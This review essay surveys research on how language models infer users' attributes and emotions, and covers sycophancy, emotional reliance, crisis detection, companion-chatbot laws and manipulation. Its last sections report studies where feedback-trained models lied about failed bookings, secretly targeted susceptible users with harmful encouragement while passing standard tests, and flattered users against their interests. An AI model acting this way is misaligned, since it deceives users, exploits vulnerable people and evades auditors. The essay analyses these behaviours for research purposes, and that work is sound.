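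The researchers also trained probes in the older way, on messages that opened with a statement or stereotype about the user. These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar messages, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on the real conversations and prompts. Probes trained on the models' own answers scored about 0.70 on those same conversations and prompts. This supports the suspicion that artificial cues make probes look better than they are, but the two tests also use different labels. On the similar messages, the correct label is the attribute the researchers assigned, while on the real conversations and prompts it is the answer the model would give.

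Averaging the 128 numbers over all the conversations gives a kind of default user. The probes classified this user as male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-meaning, but only the "well-meaning" classification had high confidence.

Holmov and colleagues compared their probes with random numbers rather than with a wording classifier, so their reading results don't answer Garg's question either. Choi and colleagues' finding is another reason for caution. If decoders reveal a model's assumptions better than direct questions do, the model's multiple-choice answers are an imperfect record of those assumptions.

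### Emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) come closer to the test that Garg wants. They studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They listed 171 words for emotions and, for each, had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters who felt that emotion. They then averaged the model's activations over the stories for one emotion, subtracted the average for all emotions and removed patterns that also varied in unemotional text. They call the resulting direction an emotion vector.

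To check that the emotion vectors respond to more than emotional words, researchers gave the model the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" with different doses. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. Only the number changed, so the model must have combined it with what it had learnt about the drug.

It is less clear whose fear the vector represents. In another version, the user feels "really great", has no pain left and wants more of the drug. The "terrified" vector was more active at a dose of 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg, especially just before the reply. The user is cheerful at both doses, so here the vector reflects the danger of the situation or the tone of the coming reply. Software that used it to read users' feelings would wrongly label this user as terrified.

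Sofroniew and colleagues separated the two speakers' emotions in two ways. First, they wrote eight user messages that called for a reply in a different emotional tone, such as one from a user who has put all his retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. The vectors' activity at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation (0.11) with their activity just before the reply. Their activity just before the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with their activity during it, so the model had largely switched from the user's emotion to the assistant's before it began to reply.

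For the second test, they generated dialogues in which the user and the assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion, such as an excited user and a melancholy assistant. They then looked for four sets of directions, one for each speaker's emotion during each speaker's turn. The four sets turned out to be two:

| | User's emotion | Assistant's emotion |
|---|---|---|
| While the user is speaking | Current-speaker directions | Other-speaker directions |
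| While the assistant is speaking | Other-speaker directions | Current-speaker directions |

The two sets of directions are nearly at right angles, so a change along one barely affects a reading along the other. The model can represent an angry user and a calm assistant at the same time, but it has no set of directions reserved for the user. The same pattern appeared when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2", so the model seems to handle users much as it handles characters in a story.

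The researchers also found no persistent record of any one person's emotion. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words. If a message mentions a calm friend and later refers to "her", the "calm" vector becomes active again at that word.

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting record of a speaker's emotion by training a classifier on dialogues in which the speaker might show an emotion, hide it or talk about something else. The classifier identified the emotion in 39% to 83% of test cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But in ordinary documents, the passages it responded to most strongly had little to do with emotion. The researchers concluded that it had probably learnt quirks of its training data, and reported the search as a failure.

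A lasting record could exist in a form that this method can't detect. The model may also not need one, because it can look back at earlier parts of the conversation when they become relevant, just as a support agent can reread a customer's first message instead of making a note that the customer is angry.

Steering with the vectors changed the model's behaviour, so they influence what the model does as well as reflecting what it reads. The researchers stress that this doesn't mean the model feels anything. The result also doesn't show how accurately the model reads real users, since the model itself wrote the stories that define the vectors.

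### Emotions in smaller models

Two studies of open models test how much of this depends on emotional words. For *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) wrote 96 short scenes with no emotional words. One describes a kitchen table set for two, with an untouched plate, cold coffee and a small urn. Keeman trained probes on six models with one to nine billion parameters, and in all six the probes perfectly separated these scenes from neutral ones on similar topics.

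Identifying which of eight emotions a scene expressed was slightly harder. In the smallest models, the score was 5% to 7% lower than for texts with emotional words, and in the larger ones it was 1% to 2% lower. One psychologist wrote all the scenes, so the perfect score might partly reflect how that person writes emotional passages. But the probe still correctly classified detailed neutral stories in a similar style.

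In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), Bollepally, Yamauchi and West made the comparison that Garg recommends. Using people's descriptions of emotional events, such as "Someone broke my window with a soccer ball", they trained a probe on Llama 3.2 3B to choose among ten emotions. It was right 63.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for a wording classifier and 10% for guessing. By Garg's formula, the probe achieved (63.6 − 54.6) / (100 − 54.6), or about 20%, of the possible improvement. The true share is probably higher, because nobody could score 100% on categories as close as "afraid" and "terrified".

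The model's replies expressed the user's emotion about half as strongly as the user's messages did, and the drop was largest for "furious". Bollepally and colleagues interpret this as a partial loss of emotional information. The milder replies may equally be appropriate, since a furious customer doesn't usually want a furious reply.

### Models that people can read and edit

An explicit user model avoids the need for probes. In *Mind Modeling*, Gena (2026) proposes that systems keep written hypotheses about a user's beliefs, goals and emotions, with a confidence level for each, and revise them over time. In one example, an elderly man hesitates and says nothing about his medicine during a robot's daily check. A conventional profile might record "often misses doses". Gena's robot would consider whether he thinks he has already taken it, whether he has forgotten or isn't sure, or whether he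 is avoiding the subject, and would then ask him.

Each explanation calls for a different response. A reminder helps a man who forgot his pills, but could lead a man who has already taken them to take a second dose. Gena warns that such a system might read too much into a user's behaviour or be overconfident, and so wants users to be able to see and contest its hypotheses. Nobody has yet tested the proposal with real users.

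An editable profile is useful only if the system acts on the edits. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) tested a film recommender that turns a person's reviews into a short written profile, which a language model uses to predict ratings. When they changed a profile from romantic comedies to crime and mystery thrillers, the internal representation shifted, but predicted ratings rose only slightly, and by about the same amount for romance, action and crime films. The ranking hardly changed, so the user would have seen much the same recommendations.

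Steering the model also failed. Mamie and van den Bergh changed the model's activations until a probe's estimate that the user preferred crime films rose from 6% to 100%, but the average predicted rating for crime films fell slightly, from 3.999 to 3.984. The model had learnt to predict scores for films that people had already chosen to watch. It could do this fairly well by learning how generous each person's ratings were, without learning which films they liked. In contrast, changing the reading on Chen and colleagues' dashboard did change the answers.

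### Age prediction in ChatGPT

Some companies already act on what they infer about users. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18 (Panzer, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*). OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* describes a model that uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, and when and how the person uses it. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page current in November 2026, adds the general topics the person discusses to this list.

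ChatGPT's age prediction is an explicit user model attached to the account, with one main entry for whether the user may be under 18. It doesn't depend on whether the language model forms its own impression of the user's age during a chat. If the system predicts that someone may be under 18, ChatGPT adds protections, such as limits on graphic violence and sexual role-play. It can do this even if the person gave an adult's date of birth, and the prediction can change later.

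Users can see their age category in the settings but can't edit it. An adult whom the system has classed as a teenager can correct this by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes these within seven days and doesn't pass them to OpenAI. OpenAI stops predicting a person's age once Persona has verified it.

OpenAI acknowledges that age prediction "is not perfect", but the help page gives no error rate. As with the distress detector, many of the accounts it flags could be false positives even if it is quite accurate. If 10% of accounts belonged to teenagers and the system classified 90% of each age group correctly, half of the people it flagged would be adults. OpenAI could reduce that share by requiring stronger evidence before flagging an account, but more teenagers would go without the protections. Its choice depends on how it weighs missing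 a teenager against making an adult send a selfie to a stranger to get the full service back.

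## Misread users, flattery and emotional reliance

An adult whom ChatGPT has mistaken for a teenager can see the error in the settings, but most misreadings give the user no such sign. If a chatbot takes a request for an honest opinion as a request for comfort, the user gets a pleasant reply and has little reason to suspect a mistake.

### Sycophancy, empathy and tact

Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or validating a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she read her flatmate's messages because she suspected the flatmate of gossiping about her. The messages confirmed her suspicion, but the flatmate found out and has stopped speaking to her. The woman asks whether she was right to look.

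| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Empathetic | "That must have hurt, and coming home to silence every evening sounds miserable." |
| Tactful | "I can see why you wanted to know. But reading her messages broke her trust, and apologising for that might get you talking again." |
| Sycophantic | "You trusted your instincts and they were right. She owes you an apology." |

The empathetic reply responds to her feelings and gives no verdict. The tactful one gives an unwelcome verdict gently. The sycophantic one gives the verdict she hoped for, although most people would say she did something wrong. All three are friendly, so a friendly tone is not evidence of sycophancy.

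Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the same distinction between emotional support and endorsement, and warn that a chatbot can slip from one into the other. They cite families who found that relatives with delusions had come to treat ordinary supportive phrases as evidence that the chatbot agreed with them.

Agreement isn't always sycophantic either. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count it as sycophancy only when the user's claim needs correction or qualification. If the woman had asked whether it is normal to be hurt by gossip, "yes" would have been the right answer.

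This makes sycophancy hard to measure. A common benchmark, ELEPHANT, uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. It checks whether a model validates the writer's feelings, softens its criticism or accepts the writer's account of the situation. Klem and Peters (2026) point out in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* that validating feelings and softening criticism can also be appropriate empathy or politeness.

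A fourth measure presents each side of a conflict to the model in a separate conversation, and counts the model as sycophantic if it tells both people they are not at fault. This is a better test, but a model that thinks neither person did anything wrong will also be counted as sycophantic, because it has to choose between "at fault" and "not at fault".

Klem and Peters compared the public versions of four chatbots with the versions that programmers access through APIs. Across the four measures, ChatGPT was sycophantic in 82% of cases in the public version and 64% through the API. The figures were 64% and 45% for Claude, and 57% and 47% for Gemini. DeepSeek was more sycophantic through the API, at 68%, than in the public version, at 61%. Researchers test mostly through APIs, so they may often underestimate how much flattery the public gets.

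### Two routes to flattery

A chatbot may flatter a user because it misidentifies what she wants. It may also correctly identify that she wants approval, and flatter her because training rewarded such replies.

The difference matters for anyone trying to fix the problem. Suppose training favours whichever reply users will rate more highly, and that users give these ratings out of 10:

| | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
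|---|---|---|
| User who wants an assessment | 8 | 5 |
| User who wants approval | 3 | 9 |

Let q be the probability that the user wants an assessment. The honest reply has the higher expected rating when

8q + 3(1 − q) > 5q + 9(1 − q), or equivalently q > 2/3.

If 80% of users want an assessment rather than approval, but the system estimates that only 40% do, it will flatter all of them. Correcting its estimate would solve most of the problem. But when a user does want approval, flattery earns the higher rating. Predicting more accurately what she wants would only make the system more certain to flatter her, so the developer would have to change what the training rewards.

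### What models assume about users

Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, looked for evidence that models misjudge users. They asked models to describe the three most likely "mental models" of the person who had written a message, with a probability for each. GPT-4o gave a 50% probability that someone who ignored reserved parking signs was annoyed by exclusivity, 30% that they were looking for justification and 20% that they were rebelling against norms.

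"Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in these descriptions when the messages were about personal dilemmas. It appeared in 12% to 16% of those descriptions on average, and in 28% of GPT-4o's descriptions of the Reddit writers. For a sample of ordinary chatbot use, the common phrases were mostly about creative writing.

The researchers then had models score nine assumptions about each user from 0 to 1, such as whether the user wanted emotional support or was in the right. They trained probes to predict these scores from the activations of two Llama models, then steered the models along the directions the probes found. Steering a model towards "wants emotional support" or "wants validation" made its replies more validating and less direct, while steering it towards "wants information" made them less validating.

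Steering models towards one assumption, that the user "wants objectivity", made replies more evasive, the opposite of what Cheng and colleagues expected. Perhaps this is because replies meant to sound objective avoid taking a position. Steering also did little to stop models from agreeing with factual errors, which a model can't correct if it lacks the right answer.

These results show that something related to the stated assumptions affects flattery, but not that the model holds assumptions the way a person does. The researchers acknowledge that the directions may partly capture features of the wording. Steering directly against sycophancy also worked, but it lowered the general quality of the replies by more than half on an automatic measure, while steering the assumptions lowered it by about 10% at most.

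AI models may misjudge what users want. In a survey about a set of Reddit dilemmas, 68% of answers said the writer mainly wanted reassurance or comfort from other people. When participants imagined putting the same questions to an AI system, 54% of answers said they would mainly expect reassurance or comfort. For questions written to hint at a wish for reassurance, the figures were 94% for asking people and 58% for asking AI. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models learn from conversations between people and don't adjust for what people want from AI.

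The gap is probably real, but the survey may exaggerate it. One group judged what a stranger was seeking, while the other said what they themselves would expect, and people may think of themselves as less needy than strangers. In a further test with more similar wording, people again expected more information and practical help from AI, but in more than half of the answers about AI, they still chose reassurance or comfort. A model's prediction that a user wants validation is often right, so misjudgement can't fully explain flattery.

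### A suspicious model that flatters less

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, found a case where the assumption and the flattery did not go together. They trained copies of the language model Qwen3-32B on invented articles and reports about how people use AI. Each copy's documents described the same 1,625 situations but gave users a different motive, such as helping others or exploiting them.

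The copy that had read about exploitative users was more likely than the others to assume that a user wanted validation rather than objectivity, yet it scored lowest on all three measures of sycophancy. This suggests that the assumption alone is not enough to cause flattery. A second model, OLMo, showed the same pattern on two of the three measures.

The likely reason is that the suspicious copy also described people seeking approval negatively. One user was wondering whether to refuse to help her husband negotiate a car repair. The original model described her as feeling unappreciated, while the suspicious copy described her as using the task "as a tool for emotional leverage". The suspicious copy mentioned manipulation, deception or something similar in 36% of its descriptions of users, compared with 8% or less for the other copies. When a model infers that a user wants approval, it may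 give that approval only if it also judges the user to be trustworthy.

However, suspicion does not fix flattery. The copy inferred bad intentions in 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. It was slightly less helpful than the original model with harmless requests, but more likely to help with malicious ones.

Kumar and colleagues also had the models play a game in which they could send some of $10 to a partner, who might return part of it. When the record showed that the partner had returned little money over ten exchanges, the suspicious copy sent almost nothing if the partner was a person, but $7.20 if it was a random device. The copy trained on helpful users still sent the person $4.30, which suggests that a model can also be too trusting.

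This experiment used deliberately one-sided documents, and the training changed many of the model's beliefs at once. It still shows that the effect of one assumption about a user depends on the model's other assumptions about that user. The model's stated beliefs about users shifted even when the exploitative documents made up only 1% of the training text, so news reports about AI misuse could plausibly affect what future models assume about their users.

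### What training rewards

The second route requires training to favour approval. Developers often train assistants on people's choices between two replies, and many researchers suspect that people choose the more flattering one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this on three collections of such choices. In the first collection, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 36% of comparisons and less agreeable in 25%. The difference was slightly smaller in the second and only 1.5 percentage points in the third.

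Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right. But in one collection, which gathers votes from the public, people also preferred replies that agreed with mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, by 23 points. In the third collection, which recruits people from several countries to study their values, the preference was slightly reversed. So whether human feedback rewards flattery depends on whom developers ask and what they ask them to judge.

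Developers also use language models as judges in training, which can introduce flattery without anyone asking for it. The researchers had Claude write marking guides for desirable qualities without mentioning flattery. Under the guide for social harmony, replies earned higher marks for avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training with 20 such guides, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% after training with guides for the opposite qualities. The effect was small even though the researchers had picked the qualities most likely to produce it, and 20 randomly chosen qualities had mixed effects.

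Anderson and colleagues argue that the deeper problem is timing. A company can immediately measure whether a user liked a reply, but it rarely finds out whether she later regretted following the advice. They want companies to offer an optional mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being.

### Training models to be warm

Flattery can also arise when nobody rewards agreement. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies to sound warmer without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

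On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The table shows how that gap varied with what the user said.

| What the message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong answer the user believed | 11 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |
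| Admiration for the model | 5.2 |

The result for sadness is the most worrying because companies promote warm chatbots to people who want comfort. A user who feels low and asks about a medicine may get a kinder answer that is more likely to be wrong.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. These models were about as accurate as the originals or better, so the warmth caused the damage, not retraining in general. All but the smallest of the warm models still did well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer could easily miss the problem. Telling a model to be warm, instead of training it to be, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

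The researchers suggest that models learn from human conversation that warm people avoid contradicting others. If so, developers might prevent the problem with examples of warm disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. The experiment used simple training methods on models from 2024, so it doesn't show how much accuracy today's commercial chatbots lose by being friendly.

### When the system remembers the user

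Chatbots often flatter people more when they have more information about them, which suggests that flattery doesn't come only from misreading people. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot can draw on memories of earlier conversations. One set of questions contained factual mistakes related to the user's interests. The table shows how well models resisted these mistakes, where 100 means that they never gave in.

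| Model | No memory | Simple retrieval of memories | MemU, which summarises memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81 | 39 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89 | 62 | 56 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92 | 60 | 53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 57 | 41 |

The models gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the question, even after adjusting for length. The memory systems also tended to retrieve memories even when none were relevant.

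Hu and colleagues report that memory lowered overall scores by 26% to 61%. That drop is weak evidence about flattery, because more than half of the questions tested whether replies were repetitive. Others tested whether the model brought up irrelevant memories, which a model without memories can hardly do.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller effect when they tested 14 models, several of them newer. Placing a short profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21 points for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to information that fitted the user. The users were invented, and their messages were written to invite agreement, so the average for real users could be quite different.

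### Effects on users' judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done. They found that the models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, a result later published in *Science*.

People responding to general requests for advice approved of the user's actions in 39% of their replies. The models' average approval rate was 47% higher, which appears to mean 47 percentage points higher, at about 86%. When the Reddit forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

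The 86% figure for general advice counts only replies that clearly approved or clearly disapproved. For a typical model, only 885 of 3,027 replies did either. Someone asking for advice is therefore much less likely to get open approval than 86% suggests, though a reply that helps with a bad plan without comment may also seem like approval.

Two experiments tested how flattery affects people. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which a forum had judged them at fault, then read either a flattering or a critical reply. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o.

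| Effect of flattery, compared with criticism | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

The study assigned replies at random, so these are effects and not just correlations. But the comparison was with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may come from harsh criticism making people more apologetic. A third group talking to a balanced chatbot would have shown how much. The study also measured what people said they would do, but did not check whether they later apologised.

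People described the flattering chatbot as objective about as often as the critical one. Flattery from a salesman is different, because most customers suspect his motives. The flattering chatbot's higher ratings also support the second route, since training on users' ratings would reward that version, which made people less willing to apologise.

### Emotional reliance

Using a chatbot may make people lonely, but lonely people may also be more likely to use one. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are lonely, and that half of the lonely people and a tenth of the others use a companion chatbot. Then about 56% of users are lonely, compared with 12% of non-users, even if the chatbot has no effect on loneliness.

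Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran automatic classifiers on more than 3 million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. Emotional conversations were rare, and a small group of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of them. Very heavy use was correlated with signs of emotional dependence and less contact with other people.

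*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a parallel trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that came closer to testing cause and effect. The trial randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. The assigned conditions had no significant effects on outcomes such as loneliness and dependence. People who used ChatGPT more did worse, but this is a correlation, because the trial did not assign how much people used it.

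OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) adds that outcomes were worse among people who saw the chatbot as a friend or who became attached easily in relationships. It says these links don't establish causes either. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* points out that the trial also had no group that didn't use ChatGPT. The trial therefore can't show whether using it is better or worse than not using it.

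In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or, as a control group, playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's social lives. This is somewhat reassuring about light use, but we can infer little from it about people who spend hours a day with a companion chatbot.

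Evidence about people who use AI companions comes mainly from surveys. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) reports on 1,131 users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, and on 4,363 chat sessions that 244 of them donated. The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026). According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), well-being was lower among users who had few social contacts and turned to companions for emotional support. This does not establish that companions reduce well-being, because unhappy people may be more likely to seek that support.

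Following people over time helps to show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a 12-month study in *Psychological Science* that found signs of influence in both directions. Lonely people turned to chatbots for company, and those who did so tended to become lonelier. This is stronger evidence than a single survey, but it doesn't rule out other causes. A divorce, for example, could make someone use a chatbot now and feel lonelier months later.

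In experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a two-year study that suggests how both effects could occur. A companion that is always available can comfort someone in the short term, but because it demands less than friends do, it may gradually draw them away from those friends.

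Together, the studies give little reason to worry about most users, but some reason to worry about isolated people who use companion chatbots heavily. They don't yet show how much of those people's loneliness the chatbots cause.

### Detecting a user in crisis

Misreading matters most when a user may be suicidal. A system can miss indirect signs, such as a man saying he is giving away his things and asking how to find a new home for his dog. It can also mistake a novelist writing a character's suicide note for someone at risk.

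As with the distress detector, most alarms can be false because serious cases are a tiny share of all users. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among a million users, a detector that caught 90% of these cases and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would find 1,350 people, miss 150 and flag nearly 10,000 by mistake, so only 12% of its alarms would be correct.

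Showing the novelist a helpline number takes a few seconds of her time, so a system can reasonably do it often. Contacting the police or a teenager's parents could do serious harm if the alarm is false, so it should require much stronger evidence. A cautious system could ask the man how he is feeling, although he may not answer truthfully.

The classifiers in Phang and colleagues' study were not designed for emergencies, but they show how a detector's design can cause both false positives and misses. Most of them flag a whole conversation if any message in it triggers them, which the researchers acknowledge can produce false positives in long conversations. The detailed classifiers also run only after a broader one has flagged something, so they can't catch what it misses.

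Long conversations can also change what a model assumes about the user. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues had three models assess eight real conversations, each with more than 500 turns, in which six people suffered severe harm from delusions that a chatbot had encouraged. As the conversations went on, GPT-4o and Gemini increasingly assumed the user was seeking support, companionship or validation, even though these users needed someone to disagree with them. In the steering experiments, those same assumptions made replies more flattering.

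### Laws on companion chatbots

New York and California were the first US states to pass laws specifically about companion chatbots. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's, SB 243, in January 2026.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users it is not human | At the start, and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation | When a reasonable person could be misled |
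| Suicide and self-harm | Reasonable efforts to detect signs of them, and referral to crisis services | A published procedure for preventing harmful content, with referral to crisis services |
| Extra rules for children | None specific to children | Reminders to take a break every three hours, and measures against sexual content, if the company knows the user is a minor |
| Enforcement | The state's attorney general | Lawsuits by people who suffer harm, for at least $1,000 per violation |

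California's definition of a companion chatbot covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots that companies use only for customer service, but it could include a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

Neither law limits flattery, and a reminder that the chatbot isn't human may do little to reduce its effect. In the experiments on real conflicts, participants knew they were talking to an AI system, and flattery still made them less willing to make amends.

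The laws also set no standard for how accurately a company must detect a crisis. From July 2027, companies in California will have to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, but those counts will not show how many referrals were false alarms or how many people in crisis the systems missed.

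## Profiling, persuasion and manipulation

A system that can tell when a user is lonely could use that inference to suggest people who might help her, or to sell her a subscription. Whether the sale is manipulative depends on how the system makes it, and researchers define manipulation in different ways.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the person can weigh. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason. Deception is manipulation that works by deliberately causing a false belief.

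Suppose a phone company uses a chatbot to get a customer to renew her contract. Showing her accurate coverage figures for her town is rational persuasion, while telling her that a permanent discount ends tonight is deception. If the chatbot detects that she is anxious and keeps describing emergencies in which her phone might fail, it is manipulating her, even if every sentence is true.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses a different definition, in which an AI system manipulates a user by covertly steering her towards an objective that it hides from her. For example, a shopping assistant might give accurate, relevant advice about kettles while a manufacturer secretly pays for it to favour one brand. This is manipulation under the second definition, but arguably not under the first.

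Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always causes process harm, because it fails to respect the person's reasoning, but it causes outcome harm only if it works and leaves them worse off.

### Two hard cases

An AI sales assistant has learned that a customer compares prices carefully in the morning but agrees to almost anything late at night. It waits until 11 p.m. to offer her an extended warranty, which it describes accurately.

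This is manipulation on the first definition, because the assistant chose that time knowing she would be thinking less clearly, so its method depends on weakening her judgement. That is true even though she knows the shop wants to sell her things and can say no. Another assistant might send the same message at the same time because she is at work all day, and that would be ordinary selling. Nobody could tell the two apart from one message, so an investigator would have to check whether the system contacts customers when they are free or when they are tired.

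In the second case, an AI health coach uses guilt to get a man to take his blood pressure pills. If it reminds him that he wanted to stay well for his granddaughter, the guilt draws his attention to a reason he already accepts. But if it has learned that he is easily shamed and tells him he is letting everyone down, it is exploiting a weakness, even though the pills are good for him. The benefit arguably justifies this, but it would still be manipulation rather than rational persuasion. The objection to shaming him is much weaker if he asked the coach to be hard on him.

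| Case | Gets round the person's reasoning? | Hides its objective? | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty offered to a tired customer | Yes | No, though it hides why it chose the time | A small loss |
| Coach that exploits shame | Yes | No | Better health, perhaps some distress |
| Accurate advice with a secret sponsor | Arguably not | Yes | Depends on the kettle |

### Why a user model might make manipulation likelier

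The main argument for worrying about user models has three premises:

1. A system that knows a person's goals and emotions can better predict how she will react to what it says.
2. Training, or the company that operates the system, may reward certain reactions, such as a purchase or a high rating.
3. Some of those reactions are against her interests, and exploiting her is then the most rewarding way to get them.
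4. So a better user model makes manipulation more likely.

Suppose an honest offer earns a shop £1 per customer on average. A high-pressure offer earns £10 from a susceptible customer but loses £5 with anyone else, because they leave annoyed. If 10% of customers are susceptible, putting pressure on everyone loses £3.50 per customer, so a system that can't tell customers apart should be honest. If it can estimate the probability p that a particular customer is susceptible, pressure pays when

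10p − 5(1 − p) > 1, or equivalently p > 0.4.

The user model therefore only has to be accurate enough to raise the estimate for some customers from 10% to more than 40%.

The first premise is true in general, but current systems often model individuals less accurately than their profiles suggest. Even digital twins built from hundreds of answers predicted individuals poorly. Still, one remark may reveal that someone gives in to pressure. Some manipulation, such as a false deadline, can work on almost anyone and needs no user model.

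Good evidence supports the second premise. People rate flattering replies more highly, so training on ratings can reward flattery. Companies can also set the objective themselves. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites experiments by Sabour and colleagues in which conversational agents with hidden objectives, but no instructions about which tactics to use, steered users towards harmful financial and emotional decisions.

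The third premise depends on what happens afterwards. If a susceptible customer has a one in five chance of realising what happened, and her complaint would cost the shop £50, the expected cost of £10 cancels the gain from pressure and makes honesty more profitable again. Penalties can therefore defeat the argument, but only if someone notices the manipulation, and a system that manipulates only a few people is harder to catch.

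### Models that learned to single out susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when training rewards a model for pleasing its users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model towards the conversations these simulated users liked and away from those they disliked, then repeated the process with the new model.

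The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, it told users the booking had gone through. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, left out the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful, and agreed with extreme political views.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy conversations more realistic by reducing the share of susceptible users to 2%. Background descriptions implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% while giving the others appropriate advice. It also did this when the descriptions did not call the susceptible users gullible.

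This pattern is hard to detect. If 2% of users are susceptible, an auditor who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. The model trained with 2% susceptible users also scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Two attempted fixes had mixed results:

- Adding examples of safe behaviour did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence.
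- Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, though, the model stopped lying about successful bookings and began talking users out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

When the model wrote out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user. This resembles the health coach's defence, except that these replies had no health benefit. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence that a model intends to manipulate.

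The study used only simulated users. The researchers acknowledge that the simulated feedback is not representative, and that one of the four tasks is unrealistic because users who choose the harmful action always have a good experience. Real people also don't have descriptions that clearly identify who is susceptible. The same behaviour appeared in larger models, but only up to 27 billion parameters. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training methods can produce targeted manipulation when users' messages reveal who will reward it, but not how often this happens in commercial chatbots.

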